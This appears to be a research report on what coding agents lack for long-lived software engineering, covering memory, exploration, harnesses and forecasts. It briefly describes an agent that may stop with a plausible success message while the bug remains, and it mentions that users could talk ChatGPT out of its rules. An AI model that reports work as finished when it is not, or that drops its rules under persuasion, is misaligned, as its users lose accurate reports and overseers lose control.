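# What AI systems need for serious software engineering: memory and exploratory problem solving

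## What software engineers do and how coding agents work

Software engineering is the work of building computer programs and keeping them useful for as long as people depend on them. Until recently, only people could do it. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now also write code. Companies sell them as coding agents, systems in which a model reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next.

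In *What Will It Take For An AI To Do My Job?*, Steve Newman (2023) drew on his own experience to try to answer how much of an engineer's job such a system could take over. Newman had written software for nearly 40 years and was one of three people behind the web word processor Writely, which Google bought and turned into Google Docs. He went through the job duty by duty and identified abilities that models lacked, including lasting memory and the ability to explore hard problems. He predicted that supplying these abilities would take a number of fundamental advances.

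### The job

*Software Engineering at Google* distinguishes software engineering from programming by time, scale and trade-offs. Code can be useful for a few minutes or several decades, a range of roughly 100,000 to one. Google Search has to keep working with every new version of the operating system, a concern that doesn't arise for a script that runs once.

The book's example is a hash table, a common data structure that returns its items in an order nobody promised. A program that relies on that order will work today but may break when somebody improves the table. This is harmless in a throwaway script, but in a system that must last ten years it is a defect from the start, even if the program passes every test when it is first written. An engineer who wants to improve the table risks breaking other people's programs, because with enough users somebody will have come to depend on the old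 order.

In this report, serious software engineering means keeping a large system working and changing over months or years, when the requirements are unclear and other people build, use and rely on the system. Writing a function to a given specification is a much smaller task, but Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, complained in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that popular accounts reduce the whole field to it.

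*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, a survey by Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) with Solar-Lezama as senior author, rates tasks by scope (one function, a file or class, a whole project), by how hard the reasoning is, and by how much a human intervenes. A task's scope doesn't determine its difficulty. A competition puzzle may require a clever algorithm inside a single function, while tidying up a codebase often takes little cleverness but requires changes throughout it. One migration the survey describes, from version 2.13 of the programming language Scala to version 3, took a year because libraries turned out to be incompatible and the new version had dropped features that the old code used.

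Three studies suggest that software engineers spend a minority of their time writing new code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft, who reported spending about 11% of their time on coding, 12% on communication and meetings and 9% on debugging. These are self-reports from one company, the response rate was 8%, and the survey counted refactoring and test writing separately from coding. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) gives a higher figure for writing code, 29%, but had only 21 participants. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an observational study of 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours, which found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. That category overlaps with others, such as debugging, which also involves reading code, so the percentages cannot be added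 together.

Newman divides a senior engineer's work into seven duties. Authorship covers code, design documents, test plans and strategy. At Writely it included a routine that worked out which part of a document the user had changed, so that only that part had to be sent over a slow 2005 connection. Solving puzzles means explaining behaviour that nobody intended. When Google switched on a new search index for its document products, the index needed about six times the planned computing power, and the team spent months tracing the excess to a few hundred heavily shared files. Analysis and optimisation involves estimates and budgets. The plan for that index, for example, relied on an estimate that a document was accessible to 1.1 people on average.

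Collaboration can be as simple as asking the person who reported a bug what they were doing when it appeared. An engineer shows leadership by persuading an executive that part of the code needs a six-month rewrite. Information gathering includes reading about a new algorithm that might fix an old performance problem. Proactive judgement means noticing, before anyone asks, that a service is getting closer to failing.

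Newman could not see how he would even pose the index problem to GPT-4, the model he was testing. The investigation had required changing the code to record more data, waiting a week or two for the change to reach the servers, and consulting the team that ran the database. None of that could be done within a chat session. Coding agents partly solve this problem by giving the model access to the files and the command line.

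### The model

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a short word or part of one. Software turns each token into a whole number before the model receives it. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes a list of six numbers. The model uses the list to calculate the probability of every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, perhaps "mat", adds it to the list and runs the calculation again.

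The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A training algorithm gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Using the model, called inference, runs the same calculation, normally with the weights fixed. If a developer spends Monday explaining the company's conventions to a model, the weights don't change. The explanation exists only as text, and it affects Tuesday's output only if software sends that text to the model again.

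The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that the limit covers the model's output as well as its input. Instructions, source files and test results must all fit within it. Anything else the model can use must already be in its weights.

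The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software sends the whole history every time, and the total grows quickly. If each step of a job adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request is 100,000 tokens long, and by then the software has sent about five million tokens in total. Providers reduce the computation by storing earlier calculations and reusing them when a new request begins with exactly the same text as the last one. Bolin explains that Codex therefore tries to add new material at the end and leave the earlier text unchanged.

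### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software that surrounds the model, runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the context window. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* describes an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function that the harness makes available, such as "search the files" or "run this command". The model can only output text, so it requests a tool by naming it and giving the details in an agreed format. The harness recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input.

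*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of slides from a 2026 course at the University of Texas, includes a sample request to fix a small command-line program that crashes when the user enters an empty search. The program should instead print "no results" and return 0, which signals success. A coding agent might handle the request as follows.

| Step | What the model outputs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
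| Read the report | Nothing yet | Combines the report with general instructions and descriptions of the tools, and sends all of it to the model |
| Search | A request to search the project for the word "query" | Runs the search and adds the matching lines to the model's input |
| Read the code | A request to open the file that handles searches | Adds the contents of the file |
| Edit | New lines that print "no results" when the query is empty | Writes the lines to the file |
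| Test | A request to run the tests | Runs them and adds the result: 15 pass, and one fails because the program returned 1 where the test expected 0 |
| Edit again | A corrected line that returns 0 | Writes the line to the file |
| Test again | A second request to run the tests | Runs them and adds the result: all 16 pass |
| Stop | A message describing the change, with no tool request in it | Shows the message to the user and ends the loop |

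Real runs differ mainly in length. Bolin mentions that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Willison estimates that a simple agent takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model, though a good one takes far more. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another widely used coding agent, describes the user as part of the loop, free to interrupt at any point, add information or redirect the work.

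The last row of the table deserves some suspicion because the basic loop ends when the model outputs a message without a tool request, whether or not the bug is gone. If the model had output its closing message right after the first edit, the harness would have ended the run with the wrong return code still in place.

### Verifiers and reinforcement learning

A verifier is an automatic check, such as a test suite, that accepts or rejects a piece of work. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from real bug reports, accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes. A verifier checks only what its author thought to test, and it can also reject a correct solution that takes an unexpected form.

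In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In programming, a verifier can supply the reward. The agents in *SIA* (2026), a study of self-improving AI, include such a verifier, a fixed program that computes the reward for each task.

A failing test therefore affects a model differently during use and during training. In the bug fix above, it added a few lines to the model's input, and its influence ended with the session. During reinforcement learning, a similar failure would lower the reward and so help change the weights, which would affect every later use of the model.

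### Model, harness and people

An agent's performance depends on more than its model. *Coding agent fundamentals* reports an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reworked the harness around GPT-5.2-Codex without changing the model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. Much of the gain came from requiring the agent to run a check before it could finish. Under the old harness, the model could request a test run but did not do so reliably. The agent would write a solution, reread its own code, find nothing wrong and stop.

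A harness can also make up for a small context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens (about 15,000 words), less than Newman reported for GPT-4 in 2023. When the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled or repeated work, the model completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43.

The choice among established harnesses, however, does not seem to determine how capable an agent is. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three such harnesses and repeated each combination unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. No harness led consistently, although some pairings stood out. One harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) quotes a 5.7-point gap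 between two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 from the Terminal-Bench paper, but that gap would need to be compared with the variation between reruns before crediting it to the harness. The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that established harnesses already supply much the same basics. A harness makes a large difference when it adds something that was missing, such as a compulsory check, or when space is very short.

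People supply abilities too, but their contribution is easy to overlook because they often make it beforehand. In the bug fix, a person decided that an empty search should count as a success, not an error. Someone had also written the test that caught the wrong return code. Without that test, the agent might well have stopped after its first edit, with a plausible message and a program that still didn't work correctly.

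So the system of model, harness and people may have an ability that the model itself lacks. For example, a model's weights don't store anything from yesterday's session, but Anthropic's harness can load saved notes when a new session begins, and a colleague can repeat what the notes left out. Newman's claim that models lack memory could therefore be true of every model on sale, even if a team that works with one hardly notices. Conversely, an agent may look capable of engineering because its users keep doing the part of the job that it cannot do.

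## Which capabilities were said to be missing, and the argument that new methods were needed

Newman wrote his essay in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He was judging that model, used through a chat window, when he listed the missing abilities. He didn't offer the list as a roadmap, because an advanced AI might work very differently from the one he imagined.

### Newman's six abilities

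Newman put memory first, meaning the ability to take in new information on the job, keep it up to date and recall it when it matters. GPT-4 had broad general knowledge but no way to absorb how a particular company did things. Its context window held about 25,000 words, which Newman generously counted as a working day's reading, so he compared the model to an employee who is always on the first day of the job. He also wanted an AI to remember its own decisions and the reasons for them, so it could learn from the bad ones.

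Engineers use exploration and optimisation when a problem is too hard to solve in one intuitive leap. They try ideas, refine them, split the problem up, gather information and judge whether an approach deserves more effort. Newman's evidence that GPT-4 couldn't do this came from two chat sessions about Writely's old problem of finding which part of a document had changed.

Solving a puzzle such as a crash calls for a similar process. But because a crash has a particular cause, whereas a design can succeed in many ways, the engineer has to rule out explanations until one remains, as Newman's team eventually did with the overloaded search index.

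Judgement and taste cover decisions that rest on vague criteria or incomplete information, from whether a few lines of code deserve another 30 seconds' thought to which technology a company should build its product on. In one test, Newman asked GPT-4 how to keep several people's edits to a document in sync, and it recommended a suitable library, which a colleague had first written for Google Docs. But the training data contained answers to that question, and Newman thought nobody could yet tell how a model would handle questions that depended on one company's circumstances.

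Clarity of thought is the vaguest item, and Newman admitted that he had trouble saying what was missing. GPT-4 would give a thoughtful answer, accept a correction and then make the same mistake again. He suspected this was related to the model's lack of any real mechanism for distinguishing its owner's instructions from other text, which is why users could talk ChatGPT out of its rules.

The last item, theory of mind, means keeping track of what other people know, what they are good at, how they like to communicate and whether to trust them. An engineer who asks a colleague about some code needs to know whether the colleague wrote it.

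Newman's summary lists all six capabilities as missing, but he had better evidence for some than for others. He thought judgement and theory of mind would be hard to assess until models had memory, and his case on exploration rested mainly on one problem. A reader commented under the essay that some lapses Newman blamed on unclear thinking could come from the way software splits text into tokens, which hides individual letters and digits from the model. That explanation is more plausible for GPT-4's errors with prime numbers than for its errors on the document problem. On the document problem, GPT-4 kept writing programs that examined the document one character at a time after Newman had ruled that out, a mistake a model can avoid without seeing individual letters.

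### Two lists from 2025

Two years later, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, named unreliability, poor performance over long contexts, and overly narrow agentic skill as shortcomings of AI systems. Narrow here means that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to do well on the tasks they practised and poorly on unfamiliar ones. All three wrote for Mechanize, a company that set out to build training environments for AI.

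The survey by Gu and colleagues is broader. In MIT's account of it, Gu complains that a model will return a large, unstructured file with superficial tests and no sign of which parts to double-check. Models also make poor use of debuggers and other tools that engineers rely on. Each company's code is different, so a model may call functions that don't exist there, or retrieve code because its name looks right even though it does something else. IBM's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* adds, from the same survey, that models must reason about how a small change to one function affects the rest of the codebase.

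| Newman on GPT-4, 2023 | Gu and colleagues, 2025 | Erdil and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Unfamiliar company conventions; retrieval of the wrong code | Poor performance over long contexts |
| Exploration and optimisation | No separate item | Narrow agentic skill, in part |
| Solving puzzles | Poor use of debuggers | No separate item |
| Judgement and taste | Effects of a local change on the whole codebase | Maintainable code and costly-to-reverse decisions, both hard to grade |
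| Clarity of thought | Calls to functions that don't exist; no signal of confidence | Lack of reliability |
| Theory of mind | Not knowing when to ask the user for clarification | Open-ended requests from customers, also hard to grade |

Memory and clarity of thought recur most plainly in the later lists, but the matches are loose. The complaint about memory had changed. Agents could now open a company's files themselves, but they were said to fetch the wrong ones or handle large amounts of text poorly. Neither later list has a separate item for exploration, which Newman had called one of the critical missing elements. Narrow agentic skill comes closest, but it concerns how well a skill carries over to new tasks, and a model could explore well in familiar settings and still be narrow.

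The lists are also not independent measurements, because Erdil and Newman had discussed the same gaps in 2023 and Mechanize had a commercial interest in the remedy it proposed.

### The argument for new techniques

Newman also argued that closing these gaps would take new methods, which a list of gaps doesn't show by itself. He made the argument partly in the essay and partly in November 2023, in comments on a published conversation about AI forecasts. His test case was a software project that would take a reasonably skilled person one week. He didn't number his steps, but the argument goes as follows.

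1. Serious software engineering needs these abilities, above all memory and exploration.
2. Language models lack them.
3. Additions such as retrieval and multi-step prompting will not make up for the lack well enough to carry a week-long project.
4. Training data for day-long reasoning and hard debugging is scarce, so further rounds of the same training will not supply the abilities.
5. New techniques are therefore needed.

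Newman supported the first step with his own history. He won silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in two successive years of high school, when he had already been programming for nearly ten years. He thought he would still have been little use to an engineering team, because doing well at hard, well-defined problems had not taught him how to plan a project, organise a codebase or work out what a badly written specification meant.

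Retrieval means searching stored text and adding the matches to the model's input. In multi-step prompting, software prompts the model for a plan, then prompts it again for each step. In his essay, Newman compares these additions unfavourably with human memory, which takes several forms, each closely integrated with thought. In the later comments, he called them rigid and said that such systems tended to work badly in messy situations. He described this as an intuition and had no test results for it.

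Newman argued that models had improved quickly because developers could train them on enormous amounts of text. There was no comparable record of the abandoned designs, drafts and revisions that go into working on a hard problem for a day or a week, so training concentrated on producing finished work in a single pass. He accepted that developers might generate the missing data, but expected this to be much harder than collecting the data they had used so far.

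His conclusion is stronger in the essay than in the November comments. In the essay, he predicts "a number of fundamental advances", each comparable to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the November comments, he calls only for some new techniques, which companies would need time to find, refine and turn into products. A better way of generating practice tasks could make the weaker claim true while the stronger one remained false.

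### Kokotajlo's reply

The conversation was *AI Timelines*, by Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues. Erdil later dated it to November 2023 in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Three forecasters discussed when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, gave 40.

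Newman considered Kokotajlo's date highly unlikely. He predicted that nobody would get AI to handle long chains of reasoning and complex debugging well enough for practical use by 2027. He would not confidently rule out success by 2030, and he expected it eventually.

Kokotajlo agreed that AI could not reach human generality without progress on memory and exploration. But he thought significant progress was already visible and predicted more within one to three years. He said he would admit to having been totally wrong if it hadn't come within four years, by late 2027. Neither forecast has reached its date yet, and both men could prove right about memory and exploration, because significant progress might still fall short of dependable use.

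Kokotajlo replied that what Newman saw as hacky workarounds might work well enough after a few years of tinkering. Unlike Newman, he thought models lost track of long chains of reasoning and were poor at debugging complex code because nobody had trained them to reason at length. He noted that earlier models had not been good chatbots either until developers trained them for it. He asked Newman for a theory of why everything the AI companies were going to try would fail.

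Newman answered that the data for such training did not exist in quantity. How much that matters depends on how many long examples a model needs, which the forecasters disagreed about. Under what they called the horizon length hypothesis, a task is harder to learn when its results take longer to appear. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while running a company may take months or years. Kokotajlo thought that training could consist almost entirely of short tasks. His rough figures were 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, then 100 million or fewer tasks lasting a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) each. Even with only one long task per million short predictions, 100 million long tasks would add up to about three million years of work. Recordings of people could hardly supply that much data, so models would have to generate most of it by attempting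 tasks themselves.

Newman also asked why, if products were late only because of tedious integration work, nobody had shown a model completing one substantial engineering project under favorable laboratory conditions. Kokotajlo compared the delay to the early internet, whose hardware could have supported many later services years before anyone built them. That comparison explains slow products better than it explains the missing demonstration, which would have needed no customers. But Kokotajlo claimed only that the models of 2023 could produce much more economic value than they did, not that they could already do the job.

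A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* thought Kokotajlo had predicted somewhat too much progress for 2024, but was unsure whether Kokotajlo had meant his scenario as a central prediction. The reviewer also found that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

Kokotajlo had invited Newman to bet, and Newman proposed two ways to measure an agent's progress:

- The agent independently completes 80% of real tasks that would take time X for a reasonably skilled engineer who already knows the subject and the codebase.
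- The agent works usefully without supervision for time X, so that it is often productive to assign it a task and not check on it until then.

He preferred the first because it was less ambiguous. He thought a much lower percentage would let an erratic system pass, and a very high one might require more than people can do. Neither version isolates memory or exploration, and Newman said he didn't know how to construct one that did.

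### The ability or its effect

Newman's first premise can be read in two ways. It could mean that an engineering system must have something like human memory and exploration, or only that someone or something must serve the same functions, so that the right fact is found when needed and bad designs are abandoned. Under the second reading, notes, search tools and helpful colleagues can meet the requirement without changing the model.

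The weaker reading is easier to defend. Newman himself later said that calculators and bulldozers outperform people without imitating them. Kokotajlo said in the 2023 conversation, when discussing inputs designed to fool a model, that an AI did not have to avoid every error as long as large numbers of agents noticed their mistakes and recovered from enough of them to keep making progress. Cotra thought AI could transform the world without learning from its context as well as people do, but expected that to take more work.

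Driving shows that extensive practice can substitute for efficient learning, though the amount needed may be very large. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, Newman contrasted a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions. Yet by 2026 he said he would rather have Waymo drive than drive himself. Waymo can use what it learns from those hours across its whole fleet because driving is much the same task for every car. A company with an unusual codebase can't offer an agent a million hours of practice, so the agent must learn from a few examples or rely on someone to write down what it needs.

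If only the effect matters, the case for new techniques depends on the claim that substitutes break down as projects grow. Newman argued this, and people can test that prediction. The difference between a database and human memory is not by itself a reason to expect failure.

### Evidence on each premise

Long-lived projects are the best test of whether engineering needs these abilities. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, on attempts to rewrite it with agents. The agents converted 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of the programming language Rust. This took a little over three weeks, during which the original project merged over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites have. Stenberg asked whether the rewrites would keep up. The conversion counts against Newman's doubts about add-ons because it was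 a far larger job than his week-long project, though the agents had a finished program to copy. Keeping a rewrite current for years would be a much harder test of memory. The missing fixes don't show that agents would fail at this, since the original kept changing while they worked.

GPT-4's failures don't show whether current models still lack these abilities. Finding out requires testing current models with tests that separate what the model can do from what its harness supplies.

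The most direct evidence about the claim that additions will not be enough comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. Lewis's experiment with a small context window is one example, but the same comparison on projects lasting weeks would be a better test of Newman's claim.

Two groups writing in 2025 agreed with Newman that data was scarce. In their survey, Gu and colleagues called for data on how developers work, including which code they keep and which they throw away, according to MIT. Erdil and colleagues compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. But they called the resulting narrowness "a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and argued that richer practice environments could solve it with existing kinds of training. This could be tested by checking whether models that practise on tasks with automatic checks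 also improve at longer work that no test suite can grade.

Gains from more reinforcement learning and better harnesses would count against the conclusion that new techniques are needed, at least in its strong form, which calls for fundamental advances. The conclusion would gain support if agents stalled until somebody found a practical way to update their weights after deployment. Jessy Lin of Engram, a company working on that approach, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* for building new knowledge deeply into a model's weights, but she expects this to be combined with the current practice of managing what goes into the context window.

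### Newman's views since 2023

By August 2025, Newman was less sure which capabilities were missing. He wrote in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, that AI systems still lacked something, but he didn't know what. ChatGPT had a form of memory by then, and he now gave more weight to continuous learning, by which he meant gaining skills and knowledge while carrying out a task. He thought that without it, a model always worked like a person in their first hour on a job.

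He also gave a new version of the data problem. Under the usual training method, each attempt at a task ends in success or failure, so it teaches the model roughly one bit, the information in a single yes or no. If the task is a month-long project, the model learns roughly one bit per month. This overstates the delay, since many copies of a model can practise at once and may work faster than people, but it does show why long tasks teach a model little for the work they require.

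That autumn, in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he named three abilities that large projects require: managing context, continuous learning, and metacognition, which means examining how one's work is going and changing the approach. The first two expand on memory, which he had listed earlier, and the third resembles the self-monitoring he had placed under exploration. He compared Writely, which took about one person-year to launch, with his later company Scalyr, which took roughly 100. At Writely, three people could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. At Scalyr, he had to study a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a category of them. He doubted that an agent able to manage Writely would be ready for Scalyr.

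He argued that full automation of software engineering would therefore have to wait until AI could lead projects of 100 person-years. He estimated the date from the measured trend in time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon was then about two hours and had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would reach 100 person-years in early 2035, after about 16 more doublings. He allowed a few more years for performance to become reliable, which put full automation in the late 2030s. With a doubling time of four months, for which there was preliminary evidence, it would come in the early 2030s.

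Newman warned against taking these dates too seriously, because they depended on a single graph. The graph also uses an easier standard than his 2023 test. It requires a 50% success rate rather than 80%, and it measures task length by how long people who don't know the codebase take. They work more slowly than the experienced colleagues he had in mind, so the same task counts as longer.

Some evidence against his doubts about add-ons appeared within weeks. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described small teams that used coding agents to build tools for their own work, then used those tools to improve the tools themselves. One programmer, Jesse Vincent, had written Superpowers, a package of instructions that makes an agent clarify the task, propose a design, write a plan and check its progress. Vincent also tells his agent to record failed approaches in a journal. These methods substitute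 stored text for memory and prompted steps for unaided exploration, much like the approach Newman had described in 2023 and expected to fall short.

He wrote that his confidence was "shaken, but not yet broken". As far as he knew, all these teams were working on small, new projects, while most engineers maintain large, old ones. The teams also naturally chose tasks that suited their tools. He still expected that on complex, new problems, agents would pursue unimportant details or persist with an approach that could not work.

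By spring 2026 he was using Superpowers himself. In Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, a podcast interview, he described some 15 personal projects built with Claude Code. One collected his messages from several services and showed him only the urgent ones. He never read the code, which was in a language he didn't know, and he almost never had to go back to an earlier version. For decades he had thought problems through before writing anything, because writing and testing took so long. Now he thought it better to build something quickly, throw it away and try again. The agent made exploration faster for him, but he still thought about its main decisions and steered it away from some wrong approaches, so his experience doesn't show how well it would explore alone.

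Newman would not yet trust an agent to the same degree with critical software. After a larger company bought Scalyr in 2021, he helped replace the system that stored and searched data for its main product. He said that if he were doing that job again, he would have agents investigate a hundred questions about the old system, since a wrong answer would not break anything. He would not let them write the new system without close human review, though he wondered whether that would change in a year or two.

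He told the interviewer that he still thought AI was quite far from the full depth and range of human ability, but that "quite far" might now mean only five years. He also found it increasingly hard to name things models couldn't do, which made him worry that he was wrong.

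## The kinds of memory engineering needs, and the limits of the context window

Newman put memory first among the missing abilities. Researchers usually distinguish at least four kinds of memory, and a system can have some without the others. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinctions to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who separated episodic from semantic memory in 1972, and to Soar and ACT-R, computer models of human thought that stored facts separately from learned procedures.

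Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about. For an engineer fixing a crash, that might be the error message, the function that produced it and the current guess about the cause. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as the time the team cached its search results and users started seeing documents they had deleted. Semantic memory is memory of facts, whether or not anyone recalls learning them, such as the fact that 1.1 people have access to the average Google document. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something, such as releasing a new version without interrupting the service. Newman's list of long-term memories also includes emotional memory, which may make an engineer wary of a module that once took the site down.

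A model's weights already hold a great deal of semantic and procedural memory, but it is general rather than specific to any one company. The context window serves as the model's working memory. Episodic memory is the most obvious gap because, as Ding and colleagues describe, developers usually build agents to reset after each task. The reset erases the record of approaches the agent tried and abandoned, so the agent may well try them again in the next session.

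### Directed and spontaneous retrieval

Memory involves retrieving information as well as storing it. In his 2023 essay for Second Thoughts, Newman distinguished two kinds of retrieval. Directed retrieval answers an explicit question, such as "where is Y?" or "how do I do X?". Spontaneous retrieval connects two facts unprompted, as when an engineer notices that a new project will conflict with another planned for the next quarter.

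The hash table shows why spontaneous retrieval matters. Suppose an engineer speeds up the table, and this changes the order of its items. A billing report elsewhere relies on the old order, but no one left a comment saying so. A search for every use of the table might return thousands of results, with nothing to mark the one that will break. An engineer who wrote the billing report may remember this dependency at once. Anyone else would have to suspect a problem before searching for it.

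Newman wanted an AI to remember the reasons for a decision, which can matter long afterwards. After Google bought Writely, his team had to choose a storage system, and he spent weeks reading designs and interviewing users of the candidate systems. He opposed the Google Drive team's system partly because it couldn't keep a detailed revision history. The team chose Bigtable despite stories that it was slow and unreliable, most of which turned out to be out of date. A later engineer who knew only that the team used Bigtable would not have known to reconsider the choice if the Drive team's system had gained revision histories.

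### Programming as theory building

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that much of this knowledge could not be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, which he called a theory, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

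His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group A gave Group B the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice. Even so, Group B proposed several major changes that didn't use features the compiler already had and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over Group B's compiler without Group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made that structure useless.

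Naur's second example is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and the annotated code. They could not think of any other documentation that would have helped. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had documentation and training, but they regularly had difficulties that the first group resolved easily.

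According to Naur, a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to meet a new demand. He thought this last ability depended on recognising similarities between situations, which, like recognising a face, can't be reduced to rules. He called this knowledge the program's theory, and said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and recommended that a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

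If Naur was right, an agent that starts each session with only the project's files is each time like a new team taking over a program after its original programmers have left. It would tend to make changes like Group B's, which work but ignore the design. Automated tests wouldn't catch this because, as Naur pointed out, programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, only some of which fit the theory.

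Naur called rebuilding a theory difficult, frustrating and time-consuming, but this may be less true for a model, which can read 200,000 lines in far less time than a person and could do it again every morning. His compiler example is also weaker evidence than he thought, because he mentions that the documentation discussed at length the facilities that Group B failed to use. A better reader might have applied that information. Barn and Clark, replying to Naur in 2011, argued that people must be able to state a program's theories independently of the program, because otherwise they can test those theories only once the program exists. That is a good reason to write theories down, but it doesn't prove that people can write down all of them.

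The objection holds for whatever a careful reader could infer from the files, but not for reasons that nobody recorded, such as the defects of a rejected database. Rebuilding the theory repeatedly is also risky. Naur warned that a revived theory may differ from the original, and an agent that forms a slightly different one each session could accumulate the kind of changes that ruined Group B's compiler.

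### An engineer who forgets every night

An engineer who forgot everything about the job each night but kept perfect notes would still have their general skills and education, just as a model retains its weights. How much of Newman's list of duties could this engineer still carry out?

If "perfect" notes are complete, they soon become too long to read each morning. At 2,000 words a day, they would reach 500,000 words after 250 working days, and reading them would take about 40 hours at the speed Newman assumed (25,000 words in about two hours). To keep the notes short enough, the engineer would have to know in advance what would matter.

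The engineer could still do plenty of the work, such as spending a day writing a routine, reading up on a rival product, or planning a server budget from recorded figures. Even the months-long search for the fault in Google's document index might go reasonably well, because a written list of hypotheses and results suits that kind of investigation.

Collaboration would suffer more. Notes can show who wrote a piece of code, but the engineer would have to look up every colleague before every conversation. Leadership would be harder still, because the case for a six-month rewrite often rests on many small annoyances that didn't seem worth noting at the time.

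An engineer who couldn't remember last month would lose proactive judgement first, because a service that is slowly approaching its limits may look normal on any given day. The engineer could add a comparison with past days to the morning checklist, but only for dangers somebody had already thought of. Notes replace directed retrieval quite well but do little for spontaneous retrieval unless the right page happens to be open.

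A model can read in minutes what would take this engineer a week, so the length of the morning hardly matters. Its main limit is how much text it can consider at once.

### How attention uses the window

A fact anywhere in the context window can affect a model's output without a search or a request, because an operation called attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. This is the closest thing a model has to spontaneous retrieval, and it makes a larger window attractive.

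For each token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*. A close match gives a high score. The layer then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

output for *i* = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

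Here *d* is the number of entries in each key. A text of *n* tokens requires n(n+1)/2 comparisons, about half a million for 1,000 tokens and two million for 2,000. The computation needed for full attention therefore grows with the square of the length, while the rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length. Attention's share of the total is small for short texts but grows with length until it makes up most of the computation.

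The earlier calculations that providers store for reuse are these keys and values, which don't change as the text grows. The store takes up memory:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per entry × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value, and a head is one of several sets of keys and values in each layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 entries per head, usually stored at two bytes each. Each token therefore takes 327,680 bytes. A full window of 128,000 tokens takes about 42 gigabytes, roughly half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Five million tokens would take about 1.6 terabytes, more than eleven times as much as the model's weights.

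*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how the size of the context window affects the cost of running three open models on rented H100s. Serving a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers often don't see this increase because providers tend to charge a flat rate per token, but OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

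### Fitting a codebase into the window

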